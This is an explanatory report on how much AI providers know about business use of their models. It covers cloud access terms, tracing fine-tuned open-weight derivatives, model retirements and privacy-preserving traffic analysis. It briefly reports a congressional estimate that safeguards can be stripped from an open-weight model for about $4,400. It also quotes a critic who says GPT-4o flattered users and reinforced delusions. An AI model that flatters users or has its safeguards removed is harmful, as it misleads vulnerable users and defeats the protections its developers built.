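Customers who used Claude on Vertex still contracted with Anthropic, as they did on Bedrock. Anthropic had separate commercial terms for Vertex customers by March 2024 (Anthropic, 2024). It could also learn who some of them were. According to a reply in the thread *Privacy, Vertex and Claude 3* on Google's developer forum, customers had to submit a request form with their Google account and Google Cloud project ID, and Google passed relevant details to Anthropic for approval.

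Google used classifiers to look for suspicious activity on its own models, and Google Cloud could log prompts to investigate it. By default, this logging covered customers on the standard online terms, who could ask for an exception, but not customers with a negotiated master agreement. Large companies are the most likely to have such agreements, and also the most likely to run a model inside a process that affects many people. Customers on either kind of contract had to avoid certain features to reach zero retention. For example, Google stored prompts for 30 days whenever a customer connected Gemini to Google Search, and customers could not turn this off.

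When Google employees review flagged prompts, they may contact the customer for clarification. This is one of the few points in any of these systems where someone might ask a customer what it is doing, and it happens only when traffic looks suspicious.

In Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's marketplace for AI models, who could see a customer's data could depend on which model the customer picked. Microsoft hosted OpenAI's models itself. The models did not interact with any service OpenAI ran, and OpenAI received no prompts or outputs. Microsoft monitored for breaches of its code of conduct and product terms, and its employees reviewed flagged content unless the customer had obtained modified monitoring. For customers in the European Economic Area, those employees were located there.

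In the same marketplace, by contrast, Anthropic ran Claude on infrastructure it managed and processed customers' prompts itself, while Microsoft handled identity and billing, according to a May 2026 answer on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's documentation and support site. Rajeswari (2026), a Microsoft moderator, told a customer that even choosing a region such as Sweden did not yet keep the processing entirely inside Microsoft's data centres. If the vendor of the claims tool switched from an OpenAI model to Claude in Foundry, Microsoft would still bill it, but Anthropic would start receiving the insurer's claims.

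A provider's visibility into customer use depends more on who operates the service than on who owns the infrastructure. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft announced that Claude could run on Microsoft's Azure infrastructure, but Anthropic still operated the service there. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that content flagged for Anthropic's review stays in storage on Azure, while classifier scores and usage data go to Anthropic's own systems. On Bedrock, AWS both owned the machines and operated the service, so Anthropic saw nothing.

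### What providers knew just before June 2026

The table describes customers who dealt directly with the provider or cloud company. A router between them could also hide the customer's identity. These arrangements changed soon afterwards. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* made data retention a condition of using its most capable models, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), and OpenAI offered a design in which customers store the content while OpenAI's automated systems check it. The table has no column for dependence because none of these arrangements gave the provider information about it.

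| Arrangement | Who the customer is | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, default | Knows the account holder | Receives it and usually keeps it for up to 30 days | Can often infer it, and can look back |
| OpenAI's API with ZDR | Knows the account holder, and approved it for ZDR | Receives it, but keeps only suspected child abuse images on covered features | Can infer it only as requests pass, or from templates |
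| Anthropic's API, default | Knows the account holder | Receives it and keeps it for up to 30 days, or two years if flagged | Can often infer it, and can look back |
| Anthropic's API with ZDR | Knows the account holder, and approved it for ZDR | Receives it, but on covered features keeps only flagged content and classifier results | Can look back only at flagged sessions |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Knows what the customer's form and AWS tell it | Does not receive it | Has the form's description, if the customer filed one |
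| Claude on Google Cloud | Knows what Google passes on | Does not receive it | Knows only what the customer tells it |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Knows the account holder | Receives it, and may log suspicious prompts unless the customer is exempt | Can infer it as requests pass, but has few logs to look back at |
| OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry | May not know | Does not receive it | Does not learn it from the traffic |
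| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Knows at least the account behind the requests | Receives it, and keeps it under its own terms | Can often infer it |

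## Open weights and tracing fine-tuned derivatives, 2023–2026

When the vendor of the claims tool uses Claude or GPT-5, another company runs the model, no matter how the vendor buys access. The vendor could instead download an open-weight model, such as one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and run it on its own servers. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them has a working copy of the model.

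### What a developer gives up

When companies run their own copies, the developer loses the control that Shevlane saw in remote access. It receives no traffic and has no account to suspend, because people can download the weights without signing a contract or paying. It also cannot recall a faulty model. Even if it publishes a better version, old copies keep working until their owners replace them.

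Users can also remove the safeguards built into an open-weight model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, warned that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to strip them from the newest open-weight model of Zhipu, a Chinese developer. According to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report estimated the cost at $4,400 and said the model's refusal rate fell from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

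A provider keeps much more information and control when customers fine-tune a model on its servers. To fine-tune an OpenAI model, the vendor might upload 5,000 old claims with the adjusters' decisions. OpenAI would hold those examples and the resulting model until the vendor deleted them, and it could stop serving the model. The examples would probably show the tool's purpose more clearly than a system prompt would. If the vendor fine-tuned Qwen on its own machines, Alibaba would have neither the examples nor the new model.

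The vendor would then own a derivative, a model made by further training, merging or compressing another model. The vendor could rename it and never mention Qwen. An investigator could try to trace the derivative to Qwen by checking what the vendor declared, comparing the two models' weights, comparing their answers, or testing for a mark that Alibaba planted before release.

### Declared lineage on Hugging Face

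Hugging Face is the main website for sharing open models. People who upload a derivative there can name its base model and say how they made the derivative, for example by fine-tuning or merging. Researchers combine these declarations into family trees using only the public pages.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models and found sprawling family trees of very different sizes. Judging by their documentation and metadata, two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, so similar descriptions are a poor guide to which model came from which. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) used a July 2025 snapshot of about the same size, with 3.02 million recorded links between parents and children. The average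 of 1.6 links per model does not mean that most models declare a base, since a merged model can have several parents and many others may list none.

A declaration works regardless of how much further training, merging or imitation has taken place, provided that somebody makes it correctly. Metadata is missing often enough that *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes a way to fill it in automatically. A derivative that a company never uploads, such as the vendor's, does not appear in the trees.

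### Comparing weights

An investigator who has both models' files can compare their weights directly. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) describes a simple method. In each layer, the investigator takes four tables of weights from the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates words to one another, and calculates how widely the numbers in each table are spread. This gives four sequences of values for each model, ordered from the first layer to the last. The investigator then rescales the sequences and checks whether those of the two models rise and fall together.

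*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) compares models even when they differ in size or split text into different tokens. It first finds the tokens the two models share. It then summarises each layer by how it relates those tokens to one another, in a form unaffected by harmless changes such as reordering the neurons. Finally, it calculates the angle between the two sets of layers, which is 0 degrees for copies and nearly 90 for independent models.

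Ordinary modifications leave the angle small. In Ritch's experiments, 100 steps of fine-tuning moved a model by about 1 degree, and compressing it to 4-bit numbers moved it by about 15. An even merge of two related models was about 8 degrees from each parent, though a harsher merging technique increased this to around 45. Two models that began from the same point but trained separately on nearly the same text ended up about 89 degrees apart. This suggests the angle reflects shared weights and not just shared training data.

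On a benchmark of 60 related and 90 unrelated model pairs, Spanner detected 96.7% of the related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. An earlier method, AWM, detected all of them, but AWM's developers had assembled the benchmark. Ninety unrelated pairs are also too few to estimate reliably how often either method would raise a false alarm among thousands of models.

Spanner missed two pairs. In one, Meta had made a small Llama model by cutting down a larger one and then training it at length by distillation, which means teaching a model to imitate another's outputs. Spanner cannot detect a model made by distillation alone, because such a model need not contain any of the original's weights. The other miss was probably due to an error in the benchmark, which listed a different parent from the one on the model's page.

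More distant relationships are harder to detect. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, tested existing methods on over 110 pairs of models. The methods recognised models built on the same base but struggled to tell two sizes of one model series from unrelated models. Some other methods, which compare the signals inside two running models, can raise false alarms. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) shows that a common similarity score can reach 0.976 out of 1 for unrelated signals when the test uses too few inputs, though a known correction fixes this.

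Ritch estimates that comparing the weights of 1,000 mid-sized models with one another takes about 17 hours and $30 of computing, not counting download time. A developer could therefore search public collections for undeclared derivatives, but it could not search models on a company's private server. Ritch's search of Hugging Face found several models whose listed parents may be wrong.

### Comparing answers

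If the weights are private, an investigator can still send questions to the suspect model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, start with random short prompts whose next word is hard to guess. They send each prompt to the suspect and to its supposed parent, and record only the first token of each answer. The similarity of the two models is

μ = (prompts on which both give the same token) ÷ (all prompts).

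No fixed value of μ proves descent, so they also measure how often the suspect agrees with several control models that are clearly not its ancestors. They call the suspect a derivative only if it agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with every control. Because each extra control is another chance for a fluke, they tighten the threshold. With m controls, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.

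Across more than 600 models, the test found 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it identified as derivatives were correctly identified. Heavy retraining can hide which model a derivative came from, and two medical models built independently may give similar answers because they were trained on the same medical knowledge.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a suspect model derives from a source model by looking for shared mistakes. It uses 40 multiple-choice questions to which the source model consistently and confidently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives. It then puts these questions to the suspect with the options in different orders and counts the matching answers. The method requires detailed access to the source model but only text from the suspect.

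Stemma detected 87.8% of related model pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate, against 19.4% for the best older methods. The benchmark included fine-tuned, merged and distilled models. Much of the gap came from formatting, because many suspect models received prompts in a chat format while some source models received plain text. When every model received plain text, the best older method detected 81.6% and Stemma 89.8%. The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest open models, which have over a trillion. Zhang and colleagues also did not test a suspect model whose owner was trying to evade detection.

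A 1% false-alarm rate is still high for a broad search. Suppose a developer tested 10,000 products, of which 100 contained a derivative of its model. At Stemma's detection and false-alarm rates, the developer would find about 88 of them and wrongly flag about 99 other products. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a score as the only basis for enforcement.

A model's answers also cannot show whether it contains another model's weights or only imitates that model. Ritch found that an older answer-based method made unrelated models from the same laboratory appear more closely related than they were, because they behaved alike. An outsider could not give the insurer's tool a multiple-choice exam even with the insurer's permission, because the tool accepts only claims and returns only recommendations.

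### Planted fingerprints and watermarks

A developer can prepare to trace a model before releasing it, commonly by training it to give a secret response to a secret trigger phrase. The developer later sends the phrase to a suspect model and checks for the response. Zhang and colleagues call such marks watermarks and reserve "fingerprint" for traits that arise naturally, but other researchers call both fingerprints.

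Fine-tuning or merging a model can erase some marks. *KinGuard* (2026) tested several marks after fine-tuning on ordinary datasets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples, and the mark from one older scheme, Chain&Hash, disappeared completely. Merging a marked Llama model with a mathematics model quickly erased Chain&Hash and another older mark. KinGuard's own mark survived nearly every time. Distillation is probably a greater threat, since a model trained on another's everyday answers may never encounter the secret trigger.

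A developer cannot add a mark to copies that people have already downloaded. It also has to be able to send the trigger to the suspect model, which it could not do if the model were part of a tool inside an insurer's network.

### How Cursor's base model came to light

In March 2026 Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying which existing model it had started from. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that a developer known as Fynn found out within hours, without using any of these tests. Fynn ran a proxy, a program that relays and records an application's internet traffic, and saw that Cursor was requesting a model whose name included "kimi-k2p5-rl". This pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with further reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

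Cursor confirmed the connection the same day, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base and describes how the company trained it further on code. According to VentureBeat, Cursor said that only about a quarter of the compute used for Composer 2 went into the Kimi base. That much further training could well make it harder to identify the base from the model's answers, and outsiders did not have Composer 2's weights to compare with Kimi's.

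Fynn had some luck, because Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, soon blocked it again, and could have chosen a less revealing name. Moonshot later said that Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models. Moonshot may therefore have already known about the use, although Cursor's users did not.

### What two House committees learned by asking

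The following month, the two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models by sending letters to companies including Anysphere, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). Their Republican chairs published the results on November 20. They found that companies were using these models widely, but that much of this use was hard to track.

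Airbnb told the committees that it ran customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or had paid one. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, would have had no sales record of Airbnb's use and no technical means of measuring it. Bot Mutiny cites the committees' figure that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading open-model site, but download counts don't distinguish a student's experiment from the start of a service for millions of people.

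DoorDash told the committees it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could move most other uses almost immediately. These answers are evidence of DoorDash's dependence on the models. A provenance test could have identified the embedded model's ancestor, but not how long DoorDash would need to replace it.

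The chairs want to promote American alternatives, and their three case studies cannot show how common such dependence is. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an "AI bill of materials" among the chairs' 12 recommendations. This would presumably record the models inside a product. With such a list, the insurer could learn that its claims tool contained Qwen and watch for warnings about it, even if Alibaba never learned that the insurer existed. Provenance tests could also help when the list is missing or wrong, since Nikolić and colleagues suggest that organisations use them to find which of their own models descend from a faulty one.

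### Whether licence terms help

Some licences for open weights require users to name the base model, which would let customers and competitors see otherwise hidden uses if users complied. VentureBeat raised the possibility that Cursor had not originally met the attribution requirement in Kimi's licence, which otherwise permits commercial use. Even when a company names Kimi on its website, Moonshot does not learn from this what the company uses the model for. A company that runs the model only for its own staff may have no public page on which to name it.

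A developer can learn more about its model's users if the licence sets a size limit. The House committees report that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company that complies has to identify itself, and the developer can ask about its plans before agreeing to terms. The developer regains some of the contact that an API provider has with its customers, but only with large companies that come forward.

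Bans on particular uses are the hardest to enforce. Nikolić and colleagues cite reports that Llama 3.1 had been used for military operations in breach of its licence. A provenance test might help prove such a breach once someone has access to the system, and the developer could then sue, but the model would keep running in the meantime. EU law also imposes duties on some companies that modify a model, but a developer cannot hold a company to a licence without knowing that the company has a copy.

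A company's size is also a poor guide to how much harm a failure would cause. A vendor with a dozen employees could fall below every threshold in a licence even if its tool decides claims for half a million policyholders.

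## Fixed versions, retirements and forced updates, 2023–2026

A vendor that downloads Qwen can run the same weights for as long as it likes, while one that calls a hosted model can use a version only until the provider or cloud company stops serving it. Anthropic retired eight Claude models between January and November 2026, and each retirement affected every customer still using the model, whatever they used it for.

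### Snapshots and aliases

Every request specifies a model, either as a snapshot or through an alias. A snapshot is a fixed version, often labeled with a date, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". An alias points to whichever version is current. Google switched its alias "gemini-flash-latest" to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. An integrator that used the alias got a new model each time without changing any code.

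The vendor of the claims tool has good reason to pin a snapshot, which means choosing one fixed version of the model and staying with it. The vendor has tested its prompt on that version. If a new version answered "refuse, pending documents" instead of "refuse", the vendor's software might crash or apply the wrong rule. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning because an application can get worse after a provider's update without anyone noticing until users complain.

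A pinned model may still behave differently from one day to the next. In a small manual test reported in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function passed every check with Claude Sonnet 4 but failed the check for safe encoding the next day. The paper suggests that Anthropic had changed its infrastructure without announcing it, but the difference could also be due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

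### How much a new version changes

An early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), found large changes between the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. Accuracy in judging whether 1,000 numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51%. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version labelled almost every number composite, so it did about as well as random guessing. It had largely stopped doing the step-by-step working that the prompt requested, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. Over the same months, the older GPT-3.5 improved from 50% to 76%.

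Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested newer models and took more care to separate real changes from chance. They put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, changing only the model's name. They counted a question as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. To check the method, they randomly shuffled the version labels and almost never found a reliable change.

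From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average scores rose on all three benchmarks Xu and Wu used, but answers to between 5% and 8.3% of the questions in each became reliably worse. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when the marking allowed small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice such a change, but a program that expects an exact format could fail. Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks on which the models sometimes failed, so there would probably be fewer changes in a tool that does easier work.

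A new model may also reject requests that the old one accepted. Many integrators used to set the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are. Recent Claude models return an error if a request sets it to anything but the default, so a vendor moving from an older Claude model may have to remove that setting as well as change the model name.

### Notice periods and what happens afterwards

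OpenAI gives the longest standard notice among the model developers, at least six months for generally available models. It gives at least three months for specialised variants and may give only two weeks for previews. But in October 2026 it gave only three months' notice for the remaining dated snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice before Anthropic retires a publicly released model. In August 2025 the company had promised at least six months, but by October it had cut this to 60 days.

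The clouds set many of their own dates. Microsoft fixes a model's retirement date at launch, normally 18 months ahead, and Google Cloud announces one after releasing the next stable version. AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers models launched on Bedrock since September 7, 2026, most of which get six months' notice. The table gives the terms for ordinary, generally available models:

| Service | Minimum notice | Calls after retirement |
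|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 6 months | Fail |
| Anthropic's API | 60 days | Fail |
| Gemini API | Varies | Fail, or go to a newer model |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | No fixed period | Typically fail |
| Microsoft Foundry | 60 days | Go to a newer model on standard deployments, unless the customer has opted out; otherwise fail |
| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Fail |

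Google can replace a model on the Gemini API, its developer service, even when the customer has named a specific version. On October 8, 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use, Google deprecated it and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google had not warned of the change in its changelog, though it may have emailed customers.

The change may have been small. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested the same two models on grading search results and found a regression rate of 2.3% with one prompt. Even that rate would mean about 230 new errors in 10,000 cases. The study also suggests that prompts with a fixed series of steps are more fragile, because a small change at one step can alter the final grade. A claims tool that checks the policy, then the damage, then the estimate might have the same weakness.

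Microsoft's automatic upgrades can be much bigger. On March 31, 2026, it moved standard deployments of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1. Standard deployments keep processing in one region, and Microsoft had not offered GPT-5.1 on them before that date, so customers that needed regional processing could not test the new model under the same conditions. In its government clouds, Microsoft usually offers one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new version arrives.

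Intermediaries can stop offering a model before its provider does. *Scheduled for Retirement*, from the German company T-Systems, listed November 30, 2026 as the last day for Claude Opus 5 on its AI service, although Anthropic will keep the model available until at least July 2027. An insurer whose vendor bought Claude through T-Systems could not rely on Anthropic's dates.

### What a retirement reveals

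To warn customers, a provider has to know who still uses the old model. OpenAI and Anthropic email customers with active use on their own APIs. Anthropic also lets customers export their usage by model and API key, so it evidently holds those figures. Google needed similar records when it restricted Gemini 2.5 to existing users in September 2026. But Anthropic tells customers who use Claude through a cloud platform to check retirement dates themselves rather than rely on an email, even where Anthropic operates the service.

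A provider's retirement warning may also have to reach users through another company. Make, a platform for automating office tasks, told its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any step relying on Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail unless they chose another model. Anthropic has no record of what each of those steps does.

Suppose two companies each send Anthropic 20,000 requests a day for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic will retire on January 22, 2027. One writes product descriptions for online shops, and the other sells hospitals a tool that sorts referral letters by urgency. Both receive the same retirement notice by email on November 23, and by mid-January both have cut their traffic to 5,000 requests a day. The first company's remaining requests come from a test system someone forgot to switch off, while the second's come from four hospitals that have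 not yet approved the new model.

On January 22 the calls fail at both companies. At the marketing company, hardly anyone notices. At the hospitals, a few lines of the vendor's code determine whether the tool passes unsorted letters to a nurse or files them all as routine. Anthropic would have seen two accounts with the same volume of calls. If it could read the prompts, it could guess that one account handled medical letters and phone the vendor, but the prompts would not show what the software did when a call failed.

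The failed calls would not show how much a customer depends on a retired model either. An account that keeps calling one for a week might belong to a critical system that nobody is watching or to a script that nobody needs. Low volume can also mislead, because a hospital might keep a backup process for emergencies and run it only twice a year. On Bedrock, customers may lose access to a model during the notice period if they haven't used it for 15 days, so the hospital's backup could stop working before the official end date.

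Some intermediaries consider usage when deciding when to retire a model. Databricks looks at the model's popularity, how much it is used in production and whether a suitable replacement exists. These factors distinguish live systems from experiments better than a count of requests does, but they do not measure how much customers depend on a model.

Customers reveal more about how they use a model when they object to its retirement. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a post on Google's developer forum, the maker of a family wellness app explained that the app's data had to be processed in Canada, where the recommended replacements did not run. Google could not have learned about this constraint by counting requests. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, another developer, who used a fine-tuned model to process requests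 in batches, could find no equivalent among the newer models.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that Gemini 3.8 Flash became available for processing in Canada on November 9, 2026. It is unclear whether the post contributed to this. Most customers in a similar position probably never post on a forum, and some may discover the problem only when their calls fail.

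### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI misjudged how much users relied on one of its models even in ChatGPT, which it runs itself. When it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without a transition period. Many users protested, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmth and others because they had built working habits around it. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on in their workflows had been a mistake.

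OpenAI gave more warning afterwards. VentureBeat reported that it gave three months' notice before shutting down the chat version of GPT-4o in its API, and the training company LPCentre links that notice to the confusion of the previous summer. The notice ended in February 2026, the same month OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Developers can use the remaining dated snapshots of GPT-4o until January 14, 2027. In May 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice for another older model, o3, and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5. It still gave "limited usage" as a reason, although the earlier protest had been about how much some people relied on GPT-4o, which a count of users does not measure.

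The case applies only partly to business use. OpenAI misjudged ChatGPT's users even though it had their conversations, usage figures and a direct relationship with them. It has less information when a model sits inside another company's product, so it could make the same mistake more easily there. But business customers usually get notice and can pin a version. GPT-4o stayed available in the API that August, so integrators who used it there did not lose access.

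Unlike ChatGPT's users, a vendor is unlikely to miss a model's personality, but it may need months to test a replacement. OpenAI could correct its mistake within days because ChatGPT's users knew which model they had lost and complained in public. A patient whose referral letter is delayed because a model missorted it does not know that a model was involved, and would complain to the hospital, if to anyone.

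### Forced updates against old faults

Automatic upgrades keep a service running but change systems that the provider cannot see. For the claims tool, an outage would probably be safer. The insurer would notice it at once, and its adjusters could decide claims by hand for a day. A changed model might wrongly refuse claims for weeks before anyone compared the results. A hospital at night, however, might prefer a slightly different model to none.

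The customer is in the best position to decide whether and when to upgrade a model, and Microsoft lets customers with standard deployments do so. They can upgrade when a new default version appears, wait until the old one retires, or refuse upgrades and let the deployment stop.

Keeping every version available for ever, as customers might like, would also preserve each version's faults. A critic quoted by VentureBeat argued that GPT-4o was especially prone to flattering users and reinforcing delusions, and that the campaign to save it was evidence of the problem. If a provider discovers that a snapshot misreads repair estimates, it cannot correct the snapshot without changing the behaviour that customers pinned it to preserve, so it can only offer a better version and eventually withdraw the old one. Old models also take up computing capacity, which is Anthropic's stated reason for retiring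 them.

A long overlap between versions reduces both risks, because customers can test the new model while the old one still works. They have to do much of the testing themselves. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that no single signal, such as the new model's confidence in its answer, reliably predicted which cases would get worse. The vendor therefore needs to rerun its own past claims through the new model. It knows the right answers for those claims, and the provider generally does not. The study also tested sending doubtful cases back to the old model, which is possible only while someone still serves that model.

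Six months is probably enough for most of this testing, but 60 days may be too short for tools that need a hospital's approval or are built deep into a larger system. DoorDash, for example, might need six months to replace an embedded model.

Some customers can pay to use an old model for longer. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a retired model, and AWS lets customers and providers make private arrangements. Under the older Bedrock policy described in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, active customers could keep using some ageing models at a price set by the provider, probably a higher one. Microsoft grants no extensions. When a customer pays more to keep an old model, the provider gets some evidence that the customer depends on it, though a rich marketing company may pay more readily than a poor hospital.

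OpenAI and Microsoft can also shorten the notice if a model has safety, security or compliance problems. The hospitals' vendor might then have only days to find a replacement, and the provider would have no list of critical users to call first.

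## Measuring use without reading conversations, 2024–2026

A provider could look for critical users in its own traffic, but large providers handle millions of messages a day, too many for their staff to read, and many customers object to staff reading any. Since 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have worked on ways to analyse traffic that show people only totals and short descriptions.

### How Clio works

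Anthropic's system, Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations"), turns a sample of conversations into a map of topics (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). That sample might include a request from a woman in Leeds to rewrite an angry letter to her insurer about a burst pipe.

First, a small Claude model answers fixed questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants. Its instructions limit each answer to two sentences and forbid all proper nouns, including names and places. For the woman in Leeds, it might write, "The user asked for help rewriting a complaint to an insurance company." Ordinary code records simpler facts, such as the number of turns.

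An embedding model then converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm uses these numbers to sort the summaries into k clusters. It picks k centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats the last two steps. There can be many thousands of clusters, but Anthropic keeps the exact number secret because spammers could use it to work out how much they can send before they form their own cluster.

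Next, a larger Claude model reads 50 random summaries from inside each cluster and 50 from just outside, then writes a title of up to ten words and a two-sentence description for the cluster. Claude also groups the clusters under broader headings, so an analyst might open "Business correspondence" and find "Write complaints to insurers" inside it.

Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. The *Clio* paper does not give the minimums, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, gives the example of discarding clusters with fewer than 50 chats. Finally, a model checks the cluster descriptions and removes clusters that contain private information. Anthropic's definition of private information includes details that would identify a 15-person business.

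### Tests of accuracy and privacy

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations that Claude wrote in 15 languages on 20 broad topics. Clio grouped the conversations into small clusters, then matched each cluster to a topic from the researchers' list. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. For a similar set of conversations about harmful subjects, the figure was 84%.

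People also checked Clio's output on real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster did not clearly belong there. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out some of the user's requests.

These are good results for large categories. But each topic in the synthetic test averaged nearly 1,000 conversations, so the test does not show whether Clio would find a use that appears only 30 times.

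To test privacy, Tamkin and colleagues had a model grade text from 5,000 conversations on a scale from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, as did about 1.5% of the summaries. Nearly all the final cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4. The grader was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but the researchers accept that private details could still get through if several safeguards failed in the same way.

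Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results of three Anthropic Insights studies and failed. The team did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description repeated phrases peculiar to that software. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will better protect privacy but also hide more rare uses.

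### What the studies have found about business use

Most published results concern consumers. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a study in which the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million conversations. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time. Gizmodo reports that the work-related share of use fell from about 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, and that writing made up 40% of work messages. The study left out company accounts, so the fall may partly reflect employees moving to them.

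United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 49% of messages asked for information or advice, while 40% asked ChatGPT to perform a task. Among work messages, 56% asked it to perform a task. The researchers released results only for groups of at least 100 users. OpenAI now updates such figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 but still covers only accounts that individuals generally manage themselves. A separate OpenAI page, Enterprise Signals, covers how organisations use AI.

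Anthropic has published more about API traffic in its Anthropic Economic Index reports, which match conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. Anthropic first included API traffic in September 2025 and found more coding and office work there than in its Claude app. Anthropic (2026) describes this traffic as mostly business use.

In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that the ten most common tasks made up 33% of API traffic, up from 28% the previous August. Most of the increase seems to have come before November, since concentration was roughly flat after that. Sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, at least doubled its share in three months. So did trading, where Claude monitored positions and proposed specific investments.

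The report does not show how many firms run the trading tools, how much money is involved, or whether a person approves each trade, all of which a provider worried about critical workflows would want to know.

For the latest edition, published in June, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously instead of for one week at a time, and sorted what Claude produced into more than 30 types. In chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's product for office tasks, 17% of these outputs were explanations and 15% were documents and reports. The new data also show how use changes from day to day. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions in the US were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

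The studies differ in how much business traffic they include:

| Study | Period | Sample | Business traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio's first survey of Claude use | October 17–24, 2024 | 1 million conversations | None |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT study | ChatGPT's launch to 2025 | 1.5 million conversations | None from business accounts |
| OpenAI's Signals, individual data | July 2024 to September 2026 | A sample of messages | None from business accounts |
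| Economic Index, March 2026 | February 5–12, 2026 | 1 million conversations from both the Claude app and the API | API traffic sent directly to Anthropic |
| Economic Index, June 2026 | Spring 2026 | Continuous samples | API traffic sent directly to Anthropic |
| Three outside studies with Anthropic Insights | April–May 2026 | About 250,000 conversations each | None |

Outsiders cannot easily fill the gaps. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that "a handful of labs" hold the data on real use. For its pilot, Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation non-profit METR design their own questions, but gave them no results from Team, Enterprise or API customers. A more recent Anthropic study on scientific research also used consumer data. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*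 (2026) reports that the study covered 207,049 sessions, about a third of them for data analysis.

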